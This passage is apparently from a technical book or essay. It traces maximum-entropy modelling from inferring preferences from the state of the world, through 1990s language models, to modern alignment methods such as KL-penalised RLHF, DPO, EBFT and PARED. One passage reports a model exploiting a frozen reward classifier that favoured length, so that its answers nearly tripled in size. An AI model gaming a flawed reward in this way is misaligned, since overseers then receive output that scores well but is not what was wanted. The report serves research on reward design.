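A person can reveal preferences without being observed at all. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from a robot that enters a room where someone has lived for a while and finds a vase unbroken in the middle of the floor. The implied list contains every state in which the person could have left the room. The probability of the observed state s₀ is a sum over all the pasts that lead to it:

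P(s₀ | w) = Σ P(τ | w), summed over every trajectory τ that ends in s₀

The causal-entropy model assigns each past a probability. The gradient is the average of the gradients for the individual pasts, weighted by each past's probability given s₀.

Suppose the person could cross the room directly, which breaks the vase, or take a detour that lowers their reward by 1. If they don't care about the vase, they take the detour with probability 0.27. If breaking the vase lowers their reward by 3, the probability is 0.88. Finding the vase intact is therefore about 3.3 times as likely if they care about it.

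Shah and colleagues built small grid worlds in which the robot's instructions left something out. When told only to reach a door, the robot walked round a vase. With no instructions, it saw two apples in a basket and began to harvest more. When it saw a toy train running and one battery missing, it inferred that it should keep the train supplied with batteries. Robots using two rival methods that penalise change avoided breaking the vase, but they never picked apples, and they let the train stop when their instructions didn't mention it.

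The inference depends on which past events the learner treats as possible. In one test, the robot was given the person's starting point, and the vase stood far from any sensible route between there and the goal. The vase would have survived whether or not the person cared about it, so the robot learned nothing about that from finding it intact, and it broke the vase. When the robot wasn't given the starting point, it also considered routes that passed the vase. The intact vase was then evidence that the person had avoided breaking it, and the robot left it alone.

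The inferred reward also depends on how long a past the learner assumes. If the assumed past is too short, almost any reward could explain the room. If it is too long, say 100 time steps in which the person picked only two apples, the learner concludes that they hardly cared about apples. Assuming too long a past has less effect on inferences about what the person wanted to avoid, because a vase that survives for longer is stronger evidence that somebody took care.

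Some preferences leave no such trace. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people want but did not put there. Their method also needs hand-written features and complete knowledge of how the world responds to actions. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-written features with learned ones and trained models to infer past human actions from the observed state. Its algorithm reproduced a skill in a physics simulator from a single state, but that state came from a policy already optimal for the skill.

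### Trajectories from unknown people

Recordings of other people are often plentiful, but nobody knows how good their behaviour is. Audiffren, Valko and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper first published in 2015, add such unlabelled trajectories to a few demonstrations. Their method, MESSI, maximises

ℓ(w) − λ × (1/2M) × Σ s(τ, τ′) (w·f(τ) − w·f(τ′))²

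where ℓ is the log-likelihood of the expert's demonstrations, M is the total number of trajectories, and the sum runs over all pairs. The similarity s(τ, τ′) is close to 1 for trajectories with nearly the same features and close to 0 for very different ones. The penalty λ therefore discourages weights that give similar trajectories very different rewards.

MESSI still treats the expert's demonstration as a choice from all possible trajectories, but the unlabelled trajectories have no implied set of alternatives because they aren't treated as the expert's choices. Instead, the modeller assumes that trajectories with similar features have similar quality, and that some of the unknown people who produced the unlabelled trajectories behave like the expert.

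In a simulated highway test, the expert avoided collisions but drove only on the left, which the true reward didn't require. MESSI was given one expert trajectory and 20 unlabelled ones. Averaged over 50 runs, it outperformed the ordinary maximum-entropy method when at least 15% of the unlabelled trajectories came from the expert's reward. When none did, it performed slightly worse, and adding more unlabelled trajectories widened the gap. Audiffren and colleagues set these proportions themselves. For real recordings, they suggest judging the quality of the unknown drivers only by asking an expert to evaluate them.

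## How did language modelling use the same mathematics?

A writer picks each word from a vocabulary, so a text is also a long record of choices from a list. Researchers at IBM applied maximum entropy to such choices in 1992, sixteen years before Ziebart and colleagues applied it to taxi routes. They wanted a better language model, which is a probability distribution over sentences. Speech recognisers need one because many sentences sound alike. A recogniser picks the sentence with the highest value of

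P(recording | sentence) × P(sentence)

and the language model supplies the second factor.

The standard model at the time was the trigram, which predicts each word from the two words before it. Rosenfeld (1996) pointed out in *A maximum entropy approach to adaptive statistical language modelling* that "gold prices fell to" and "gold prices fell yesterday to" are likely to be followed by much the same words, yet a trigram model treats them as unrelated contexts. IBM researchers had asked people to guess the next word of a document from everything before it. In 40% of the cases where people beat the trigram model, the right word or a related one had already appeared in the document.

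### Two clues about one word

Rosenfeld captured this longer-range evidence with triggers. A trigger is a pair of words such as LOAN → BANK, where an earlier LOAN changes the probability that the next word is BANK. Triggers were difficult to combine with the evidence from the immediately preceding words.

Suppose BANK accounts for 200 of the 100,000 words in a training text. It fills 70 of the 5,000 positions that follow THE, so its estimated probability there is 1.4%. It also fills 70 of the 10,000 positions where LOAN has appeared earlier in the document, which gives an estimate of 0.7%. Both clues are present at 500 positions, where the two estimates disagree. Among older methods, linear interpolation takes a weighted average of the estimates, while back-off picks one.

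Rosenfeld's model requires each estimate to hold only on average. The probability of BANK must average 1.4% over all positions after THE, and 0.7% over all positions after an earlier LOAN. Together with BANK's overall rate of 0.2%, these constraints give the following maximum-entropy model:

| Context | Positions | Probability of BANK |
|---|---|---|
| After THE, LOAN earlier | 500 | 4.83% |
| After THE, no LOAN | 4,500 | 1.02% |
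| After another word, LOAN earlier | 9,500 | 0.48% |
| Neither | 85,500 | 0.10% |

When both clues are present, BANK is far more likely than under either estimate alone, a result that no weighted average of the two could produce. THE multiplies the odds of BANK by 10.5 and LOAN multiplies them by 4.9, which correspond to weights of 2.35 and 1.59. The 4.83% is still a guess, because no constraint covers the two clues together. If BANK actually filled only 10 of those 500 positions, the modeller would need to add a feature for the combination to correct the model.

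In the general formula, h is the history (all the words so far) and v is a candidate for the next word:

P(v | h) = exp(w·f(h, v)) / Z(h), where Z(h) = Σ exp(w·f(h, v′)), with the sum over the vocabulary

The feature for LOAN → BANK equals 1 if h contains LOAN and v is BANK, and 0 otherwise. The language model is the logit model of choice from a list, with one list per position in the text.

### Fitting by iterative scaling

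Rosenfeld fitted the weights with generalised iterative scaling, an algorithm that Darroch and Ratcliff published in 1972. It needs features that are never negative and that add up to the same total M for every outcome. If they don't, the modeller adds a slack feature that makes up the difference. Each round computes the model's expected value of every feature, compares it with the observed average f̄ⱼ, and changes the weight by

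Δwⱼ = (1/M) × log(f̄ⱼ / expected fⱼ)

The weight increases for a feature that is too rare under the model and decreases for one that is too common. Gradient ascent uses the difference between the same two averages, whereas iterative scaling uses their ratio.

The three routes with 0, 1 and 2 left turns illustrate the method. The slack feature is 2 minus the number of turns, so M is 2. With all weights at zero, the model's averages are 1 for turns and 1 for slack, while the observed averages are 0.5 and 1.5. The weight on turns therefore changes by ½ log 0.5 and the weight on slack by ½ log 1.5. The probabilities depend only on the turn weight minus the slack weight, which is now −0.549. The next two rounds give −0.734 and −0.799, converging to the same −0.834 as before.

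*Cluster Expansions and Iterative Scaling for Maximum Entropy Language Models*, by Lafferty and Suhm, gives the formula with its factor of 1/M. Rosenfeld's printed version omits the factor, so it is correct only when M is 1. Otherwise the steps are M times as long and the proof of convergence no longer applies.

Rosenfeld tested the program on a case with a known answer, using perplexity as the score. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits of surprise per word. A perplexity of 100 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely words. A model based only on word frequencies had a perplexity of 962 on its training text. Rosenfeld calculated that one trigger per word should lower this to about 739, and after ten rounds the program reached 739.4.

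Each round takes a lot of computation because every history needs its own normalising constant. With 38 million words of text and a vocabulary of 20,000, a direct calculation adds up about 760 billion terms. Lafferty and Suhm reduced this work by using the fact that a word with no active feature contributes exp(0) = 1 to Z(h). The program can therefore start from the size of the vocabulary and correct only for the words with active features. Many histories share the same corrections. On a model of telephone conversations, their method made the calculation more than 200 times faster, though they warn that it helps little when many features overlap.

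### Results on the Wall Street Journal

A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 400 million trigger pairs. Rosenfeld discarded pairs that appeared together in fewer than nine documents or carried too little information about the next word, which left 1.4 million, and then used at most the three best triggers for each word. The best trigger for HARVEST was CROP, but for 68% of words it was the word itself.

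Rosenfeld trained models on three amounts of text from the *Wall Street Journal* and measured their perplexity on 325,000 words of new text. Some of the models included a cache, which raises the probability of words and word pairs that have already appeared in the document.

| Training words | Trigram | Trigram and caches | Maximum entropy | Maximum entropy, trigram and caches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
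| 1 million | 269 | 193 | 203 | 163 |
| 5 million | 173 | 133 | 123 | 108 |
| 38 million | 105 | 88 | 86 | 71 |

Rosenfeld's headline result, a 32% to 39% reduction in perplexity, compares the last column with the plain trigram. Part of that reduction comes from the caches. The maximum-entropy model alone reduced perplexity by 18% to 29%, and adding it to a trigram that already had caches reduced it by 16% to 19%.

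The way the evidence was combined mattered, as well as the extra evidence itself. Rosenfeld and a colleague had earlier used interpolation to combine triggers with a trigram, which reduced perplexity by about 10%, compared with 23% for maximum entropy. Rosenfeld concedes that this comparison was not well controlled. A more careful one, using pairs of words a short distance apart, gave reductions of 2% with interpolation and 8% with maximum entropy.

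Speech recognition improved less. On 424 utterances by four speakers, the share of wrong words fell from 19.9% to 17.9%, a reduction of 10%. It fell to 17.1%, a reduction of 14%, when the recogniser had the correct transcript of each earlier sentence, which a person dictating would have to supply. Rosenfeld explains that perplexity depends only on the probabilities of sentences people produced. A model can assign far too much probability to a few wrong sentences with hardly any effect on its perplexity, and a recogniser that searches for the highest score may then pick one of them. Similarly, a planner that searches for the route or answer with the highest fitted reward may pick one whose fitted reward is far too high.

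Training the three models took less than 1 day, 12 days and more than 200 days of computing on a workstation of the time. To finish the largest in two to three weeks, Rosenfeld left out word pairs and triples that occurred fewer than nine times. That probably explains why its 18% advantage over the trigram model was the smallest of the three.

### Whole sentences

These models all multiply next-word probabilities together. Chen and Rosenfeld (1999), in *Efficient sampling and feature selection in whole sentence maximum entropy language models*, objected that this makes it hard to express properties of a sentence as a whole. Examples are its length, whether its subject and verb agree, and whether it parses. With Xiaojin Zhu, they developed a model that scores complete sentences:

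P(s) = P₀(s) exp(w·f(s)) / Z

Here P₀ is a base distribution, such as a trigram model, and the features can be any computable properties of the sentence. Rosenfeld (2000), in *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling*, stresses that Z is now a single constant. It cancels when a recogniser compares two candidate sentences, so the model takes little computation to use once fitted.

Fitting is the hard part, because the expected features are now averages over every possible sentence. There are about 10⁴³ ten-word sequences from a vocabulary of 20,000 words. On a road network, two passes avoid such a sum because a route's features add up state by state. Whether a sentence parses depends on all its words together, so the same shortcut isn't available. The modeller can instead draw sample sentences s₁, s₂, … from P₀ and reweight them:

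expected fⱼ ≈ Σᵢ fⱼ(sᵢ) exp(w·f(sᵢ)) / Σᵢ exp(w·f(sᵢ))

This works poorly for rare features. Suppose a construction occurs in one real sentence in 1,000 but in only one in 10,000 drawn from the trigram model. A sample of 100,000 sentences from the model then contains about ten examples, and chance typically changes that number by about three. Rosenfeld considers the rarity of the features a worse bottleneck than their number. Schofield, in *Fitting maximum entropy models on large sample spaces*, likewise found that reweighting is feasible as long as the sampler does not under-represent any feature too severely. Finn and colleagues had the same problem with their robot arm.

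Zhu, Chen and Rosenfeld (1999), in *Linguistic features for whole sentence maximum entropy language models*, parsed real telephone conversations and text generated by a trigram model, and found 6,798 grammatical patterns that were significantly more common in one than in the other. Adding these patterns as features brought only small improvements in perplexity and speech recognition. *Residual Energy Based Models for Text Generation* later used the same formula with a neural language model as P₀.

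### Adding features automatically

Comparing real text with a model's output is one way to find missing features. Della Pietra, Della Pietra and Lafferty (1995), in *Inducing Features of Random Fields*, gave an algorithm for finding them. It starts with a base distribution and a pool of simple candidate features. For each candidate, it calculates the gain, the largest increase in average log-likelihood that could come from changing only that candidate's weight. It adds the candidate with the highest gain, refits all the weights, and repeats. Later candidates can combine a feature already in the model with a simple one.

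For a yes/no feature, the calculation needs only two numbers. Let a be the share of observed cases that have the feature and b the share the current model expects. Then

best weight = log[ a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a)) ]

gain = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Here are two candidates for a model of taxi routes:

| Candidate | Expected by model | Observed | Best weight | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
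| Uses a motorway | 50% | 80% | 1.39 | 0.193 |
| Uses a toll bridge | 1% | 4% | 1.42 | 0.026 |

The toll bridge has a slightly larger weight, but the motorway improves the model's predictions more than seven times as much. A large weight therefore doesn't show that a feature explains much of the behaviour.

Della Pietra and colleagues tested the algorithm on English spelling, starting from a model in which every string of characters of a given length was equally likely. The algorithm first added a feature for lower-case letters with a weight of 1.944, which makes a string about seven times as likely with a lower-case letter in a given position as with any other character there. Strings drawn from that model included "kguv" and "mlj". Once it had 1,000 features, including the ending "-ing" and a strong penalty on a capital straight after a lower-case letter, the model produced "was", "homes"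 and "thing", along with near-words such as "reloverated".

The gain is only an estimate of a feature's value, because adding the feature may require large changes to the other weights. The search can also add too many features. With one feature for each training example, a model can reproduce the training data almost perfectly but predict nothing else.

Rosenfeld considered choosing triggers in a similar way but judged it infeasible for 40 million words of text. He instead ranked the triggers separately, which left a lot of overlap between them. This may be why using six triggers per word rather than three lowered perplexity only from 134 to 130.

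### From sentences to routes

The two fields' methods correspond closely:

| Language modelling | Reward inference |
|---|---|
| Sentence | Trajectory |
| Next word, given the history | Next action, given the state |
| Training text | Demonstrations |
| Trigger, such as LOAN → BANK | Road feature, such as miles of motorway |
| One normalising constant per history | Action-by-action normalisation |
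| One normalising constant for all sentences | Whole-route normalisation |
| Trigram model as P₀ | Base distribution |
| Sentences drawn from a trigram | Trajectories drawn from a robot's policy |

The dispute about label bias carries over as well, since a word-by-word model divides probability separately at each step.

The weights mean different things in the two fields. In the language model, the weight of 1.59 on LOAN → BANK means that an earlier LOAN makes BANK more likely in this text, not that reporters like the word. Rosenfeld notes that CEASEFIRE might be a good trigger for IRAQ in 1991 and for SARAJEVO in 1995. The news had changed between those years, but the reporters' preferences may not have. Word patterns also differ between publishers. A trigram model trained on the *Wall Street Journal* had a perplexity of 105 on new articles from that paper and 206 on Associated Press stories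 from the same period.

The same formula can be fitted to data in which nobody chose anything. A modeller could fit it to the paths of leaves blowing down a street and get a positive weight on distance downwind. Interpreting the weights as preferences requires assuming that the person could have done something else and tended to pick whatever they valued more. That is plausible for a taxi driver with several routes to the airport, but much less so for a reporter's nouns, most of which depend on what happened that day.

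Language modellers also had little need to choose between explanations that predicted text equally well. Rosenfeld fitted one model in which each word triggered itself and another in which all forms of a word, such as ACCUSE and ACCUSED, triggered one another. Their perplexities on new text were 756 and 758. Someone who wants to know what a person values does have to choose between explanations that predict equally well.

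### Why neural networks took over

Models built from listed features learn about each feature separately. Rosenfeld wrote in 2000 that, to such a model, BANK is no closer to LOAN than to BRAZIL. So what the model learns about LOAN → BANK doesn't help it with MORTGAGE → LENDER unless the modeller groups the words by hand. Adding more text helps only slowly. Even after 38 million words of newspaper articles, a third of the three-word sequences in new articles from the same source had not appeared before.

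*A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) replaced the separate entries with learned vectors. Each word in a vocabulary of about 17,000 became a list of 30 to 100 numbers, trained together with the rest of the network. Words that play similar roles should end up with similar numbers, and similar inputs give similar predictions. Training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" can therefore raise the probability the network assigns to "A dog was running in a room", although the two sentences share only the word "in". A list of word combinations would need a separate entry for every variation. On two collections of text, the network clearly outperformed the best models based on short word sequences.

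The network's last step uses the same exponential formula, with w·f(h, v) replaced by a score for each word. In the simplest version, the score is a constant for the word plus a weighted sum of the hidden layer's outputs. If those outputs stayed fixed, this would be a maximum-entropy model with the outputs as its features. The network did not reduce the computation needed, since Bengio and colleagues report that scoring every word in the vocabulary was still the main bottleneck. Its advantage was that it learned features that many words could share. But these features are unlabelled, so nobody can look up the weight on LOAN → BANK as they could in Rosenfeld's model.

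## What does the same idea do with today's language models?

A neural language model has no labelled weights to read, but it can still serve as a base distribution. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, started from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and set targets for the averages of its output. For example, every text should be about sport, and half should mention a female character. They looked for the distribution that meets the targets and otherwise stays as close as possible to GPT-2.

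The targets here come from the modeller instead of from someone's behaviour, but the mathematics is the same. With the relative entropy KL(p‖a) as the measure of distance, where a(x) is the pretrained model's probability for a text x, the solution is the exponential formula with a as its base distribution:

p(x) = a(x) exp(w·f(x)) / Z(w)

This is the whole-sentence model of the 1990s with GPT-2 in place of the trigram model. Khalifa and colleagues report that they came across the earlier work only while preparing the final version of their paper.

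### From 10% to 50%

Suppose 10% of a model's answers contain a joke, and the target is 50%. The formula multiplies the probability of every joking answer by exp(w) and then rescales everything, so w must satisfy

0.1 exp(w) / (0.9 + 0.1 exp(w)) = 0.5

This gives exp(w) = 9, so the weight is ln 9, or about 2.20, and Z is 1.8. Each joking answer becomes 9/1.8 = 5 times as likely as before, and every other answer 0.56 times as likely. The divergence from the original model is

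0.5 ln 5 + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.51 nats

Joking answers keep their probabilities relative to one another, and so do the serious ones. A model could also reach 50% by telling one joke over and over. If that joke made up one in 1,000 of the original joking answers, the divergence would be 3.96 nats, of which 0.51 pays for reaching the target and 3.45 for the repetition. The two parts always add up in this way. For any distribution c that meets the targets,

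KL(c‖a) = KL(c‖p) + KL(p‖a)

so every alternative to p is further from the original model.

If every answer has to contain a joke, no finite weight is large enough, as with the driver who never turned left. As the weight goes to infinity, the formula removes the answers without jokes and rescales the probabilities of the rest, which gives a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

### Fitting the weights and training a writer

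To estimate the expected features, Khalifa and colleagues draw 20,000 texts from the pretrained model and reweight them by exp(w·f(x)), as in the whole-sentence models. They adjust w until this estimate is close to the target. The sample doesn't depend on w, so they need to generate it only once. If 100 of 1,000 sampled answers are joking, the estimated share of joking answers is 23% at a weight of 1, 45% at a weight of 2 and 50% at 2.20. The method works poorly for rare features, just as it did in the 1990s. The stopping rule is also loose, because they stop once the squared distance to the targets falls below 0.01, so a fit with a single target of 50% can stop at about 40%.

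The fitted formula can compare the probabilities of two finished texts, but it can't write one. For that, Khalifa and colleagues train a copy of GPT-2, called π here, to imitate p:

1. Draw a text x from a sampler q, which is GPT-2 itself at first.
2. Adjust π to make x more likely, with a step proportional to a(x) exp(w·f(x)) / q(x).
3. Whenever π is closer to p than q is, use π as the new sampler.

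In the joke example, the first steps are nine times as large for joking answers as for serious ones. Once the sampler matches p, all the steps are the same size. Replacing the sampler matters most for rare features. GPT-2 uses the word "Vampire" in about 9 texts out of 100,000, so only about one in six batches of 2,048 texts contains it. In their tests, replacing the sampler sped up training, and it helped more with rarer words. Each new set of weights still requires a new training run. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) instead trains a single generator that takes the desired tilt as an input, and in its main test the generator produces molecules.

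For the main test of averages, Khalifa and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies and then set three kinds of target:

| Targets | Feature | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four averages at once | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | Business and politics | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
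| | Sport | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Scientists only, half of them women | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |

(The paper's text gives 35.6% for the first result.) All the averages moved toward their targets, but those that started furthest away ended well short. The loose stopping rule may explain part of the gap.

The network's own limits probably account for more. To test these, Khalifa and colleagues generated a million texts, kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing", and fine-tuned GPT-2 on most of them. The version that best predicted the remaining texts used the word in only 56% of its outputs. Further training raised the share, but by then the network was memorising its examples. So the formula can define a distribution that a given network has trouble learning.

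The features are also crude. Whether a biography counts as being about a woman depends on its share of female pronouns, and the word list for science includes "student". The method controls what the feature measures, which may differ slightly from what the modeller intended.

### Fixing the reward instead

Developers more often start from a reward. In the standard procedure, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, they fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers. They then train the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for departing from the model they started with:

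maximise Σₓ p(x) r(x) − β KL(p‖a)

A larger β keeps the model closer to the original. To find the optimum, define

p*(x) = a(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log p*(x) − β log a(x) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(x) in the objective turns it into

β log Z − β KL(p‖p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. The divergence in the second is zero when p = p* and positive otherwise, so p* is the optimum. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, v·f(x), then

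p*(x) = a(x) exp((v/β)·f(x)) / Z

which is the formula Khalifa and colleagues use, with w = v/β. Zeng and colleagues present the same optimum as a model of human choice, in which a person has a default way of acting and finds it costly to depart from it.

The two approaches differ in what the modeller fixes. Khalifa and colleagues fix the averages and solve for the weights. A developer who maximises a penalised reward fixes the reward and β, and accepts whatever averages follow. Suppose each joking answer earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0:

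| β | Weight (1/β) | Answers with a joke | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.455 | 2.20 | 50% | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 94% | 1.96 |

A β of 0.455 produces 50% only for a model that started at 10%. With the same reward and penalty, a model that started at 1% would reach 8%, and one that started at 30% would reach 79%. Reaching 50% would require a weight of 4.60 for the first of these two models and 0.85 for the second.

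Target averages suit a goal that concerns the whole collection of outputs, such as the share of biographies that are about women. A reward that scores one text at a time can't directly express this goal, because the share depends on all the biographies together. A reward is more natural when the quality of an answer doesn't depend on how many others resemble it, as with correct solutions to a problem.

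In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the original model as a prior, exp(r(x)/β) as evidence, and the optimum as the posterior. They stress that without the penalty, the best policy is to produce the highest-scoring text every time, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They also distinguish choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to reach the right one.

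Khalifa and colleagues' comparisons include an example of the second. They trained GPT-2 to write very positive texts and drew 10,000 samples from each method. Training with a divergence penalty produced one sentence 4,418 times and another 3,560 times, while the examples they print from their own method each appeared once. The formula can't explain this repetition, because it preserves GPT-2's relative probabilities for texts with equal reward, and GPT-2 wrote those two sentences far less often.

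The difference may be partly because the two methods measure distance from the target in opposite directions. Penalised reward maximisation minimises KL(π‖p*), an average over texts the current model writes, so good texts it has stopped writing no longer contribute. Khalifa and colleagues minimise KL(p‖π), an average over the target distribution, which heavily penalises a model for leaving out texts the target includes.

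Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view doesn't yet explain why the average reward rises during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence. The exponential formula implies this relationship close to the original model, because the average reward there rises in proportion to 1/β and the divergence in proportion to 1/β². But this applies to the optimal models for different values of β, and a model in training may not pass through them.

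Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the formula to write the reward as β log(p(x)/a(x)) plus a constant. It then fits the language model directly to pairwise comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### Matching the features of a model's own output

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, return to matching averages, but they take the targets from real text. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict each token, a word or piece of a word, from the real text before it. In use, the model has to continue from its own output, where an early mistake affects everything that follows. Their method, energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), has the model write its own continuations during training. For each prompt, it reduces

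‖ average f over the model's continuations − average f over real continuations ‖²

The features are a list of thousands of numbers. They are the internal activations of a frozen copy of the original model, taken at a quarter, half and three quarters of its depth as it processes the prompt and continuation.

For each prompt, the model writes four continuations of eight tokens. A continuation ŷ earns the reward

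2 f(ŷ) · ( f(y) − average f of the other three )

where y is the real continuation. Take jokes as the only feature again, and suppose half of the real answers contain one. If the model jokes in 10% of its answers, a joking answer earns 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8 on average. At 30% it earns 0.4, at 50% nothing, and at 60% it loses 0.2. The gap between observed and expected features thus plays the part of the weights. In practice, Jelassi and colleagues also rescale the features so that a few don't dominate, and they mix in some ordinary next-token training.

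They compared EBFT with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program earns a reward if it passes its tests, and a translation earns one for overlapping with a reference translation, on a scale called BLEU. For code they used a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and for translation a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion. The training data were 100,000 coding questions with solutions, 40,000 samples of raw Python code and 100,000 pairs of translated sentences. Every method made two passes over its data. The table gives the best results they report for each method without a preliminary round of supervised training:

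| Task | Measure | Original | Supervised | RLVR | EBFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding questions | Solved in one attempt | 48.4% | 48.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
| | Solved within 16 attempts | 71.5% | 72.8% | 75.2% | 77.1% |
| | Next-token loss | 0.338 | 0.289 | 0.774 | 0.207 |
| | Feature-matching loss | 0.361 | 0.315 | 0.442 | 0.258 |
| Raw code | Solved in one attempt | 47.3% | 50.4% | – | 54.8% |
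| | Next-token loss | 0.631 | 0.501 | – | 0.499 |
| | Feature-matching loss | 0.369 | 0.321 | – | 0.320 |
| Translation | Quality (COMET score) | 0.644 | 0.717 | 0.697 | 0.725 |
| | Next-token loss | 1.870 | 1.782 | 2.454 | 1.670 |
| | Feature-matching loss | 0.637 | 0.690 | 0.641 | 0.578 |

On coding questions and translation, EBFT lowered the next-token loss further than supervised fine-tuning did, although supervised fine-tuning minimises that loss directly. On coding questions, it did so even without the added next-token training. RLVR did better than EBFT on some measures. After a preliminary round of supervised training, RLVR solved 52.9% of coding problems in a single randomly sampled attempt, against 50.8% for EBFT with the same start. It also had a higher BLEU score in translation, where BLEU was its reward.

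Closer matching probably doesn't explain all of the gains. On raw code, EBFT and supervised fine-tuning ended with almost identical feature-matching and next-token losses, yet EBFT solved 4.4 percentage points more problems. When Jelassi and colleagues gave the feature network random weights, performance fell only modestly. A feature network more than four times as large brought no further gain. The features evidently don't need to stand for anything a person would recognise, so EBFT doesn't produce a list of preferences that people can read.

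EBFT is a relative of a maximum-entropy fit. Jelassi and colleagues prove that if the loss included a penalty of κ KL(p‖a), the optimum for each prompt would be the original model multiplied by exp(w·f) and rescaled, with separate weights for every prompt. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = (2/κ) × (observed f − expected f)

With κ at 0.1, the model that starts at 10% jokes and aims for 50% would stop at 41%, with a weight of 1.83. That would be a regularised maximum-entropy fit. But the experiments omit the penalty, and EBFT never computes w. Without the penalty, every distribution that matches the averages has the same feature-matching loss, so the loss doesn't favour the one closest to the original model.

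### A reward over eight named features

PARED, the method in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026), learns a reward from demonstrations using features that people can read. Although the title mentions humans, the demonstrations came from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which answered the same prompts once for adults and once for children. Each answer has eight features: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, the proportions of five automatically identified topics, and length.

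For each audience, PARED fits a logistic classifier that estimates the probability D that an answer is a demonstration rather than one the model generated. The classifier uses the eight features, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all. The reward is log D. The language model trains on this reward with a divergence penalty, and PARED keeps refitting the classifier as the model's answers change. The classifier can do no better than chance if and only if the averages of all 44 terms agree between the demonstrations and the answers it compares them with.

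Its weights are related to maximum-entropy weights, but they change during training. Suppose half of the demonstrations contain a joke, and a classifier with only that feature compares them with the model's current answers:

| Model's answers with a joke | Classifier's weight on jokes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 |
| 30% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0 |

The first weight is ln 9, as in the maximum-entropy fit. Once the model matches the demonstrations, the weight is zero, even though the demonstrator's liking for jokes hasn't changed. A PARED weight therefore describes how the demonstrations differ from the answers they are compared with, and it can be read as a preference only relative to those answers.

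PARED is also related to a maximum-entropy fit, but it never estimates a normalising constant. Its actual procedure isn't aimed precisely at matching, because half of the classifier's fitting weight stays on the initial data, which include the model's answers from before training. In the joke example, the average of old and new answers reaches 50% only when the model jokes 90% of the time, so the reward would keep favouring jokes until then unless the penalty stopped the increase first. The penalty is weak (β = 0.01). For a fixed classifier, the optimum would be a(x) D(x)¹⁰⁰ / Z, which favours an answer rated 0.9 over one rated 0.8 by an extra factor of about 130,000.

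Wiliński and colleagues trained two small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3-4B, with 4,000 demonstrations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original chat model on 400 new prompts per audience. It judged every pair in both orders, and pairs with conflicting verdicts counted as ties. The table gives the share of the remaining comparisons that the trained model won:

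| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Fixed reward | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Supervised, then fixed reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Supervised, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |

The fixed reward is the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Learning how to combine the features improved results for Qwen after supervised training, but for Gemma the average did better by 14 percentage points. Even for Qwen, the 95% intervals for PARED (83.0% to 88.2%) and DPO (78.9% to 84.7%) overlap, and they don't account for variation between training runs or the judge's stylistic preferences.

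PARED helped with fewer demonstrations too. With 500, Qwen won 57.9% of comparisons after supervised training, 64.6% after PARED alone and 65.5% after both. In a test with demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2 and different prompts, the win rates were 56.1%, 71.7% and 66.6%, in the same order. Using the reward to pick the best of 16 answers from another model, without any training, beat a random pick 58.2% of the time.

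Readable features helped Wiliński and colleagues find a fault in the classifier when they froze it after its first fit. It gave length a positive weight, +2.57 for adults and +3.75 for children. Qwen's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens during training, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier scored a demonstration above one of Qwen's answers only about 8% of the time, and Qwen's win rate was 58.1%. With refitting, answers averaged 648 tokens and the win rate was 85.8%. Leaving length out of the feature list worked about as well, with win rates of 83.7% for a frozen classifier and 84.6% for a refitted one.

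The win rates don't track how closely the features match. Wiliński and colleagues measured the distance between the model's and the demonstrations' feature distributions on new prompts. When they trained Qwen with PARED alone, the distance fell by 69%, from 0.0650 to 0.0199. Starting from the supervised version produced the highest win rate, but the distance rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236.

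## How much can be learned from little feedback?

PARED learned from hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, but one person might record only a few dozen trips or answer fifteen questions. Feature averages from such a small sample contain errors, and fitting weights to these averages can magnify the errors.

### How many demonstrations fix the averages

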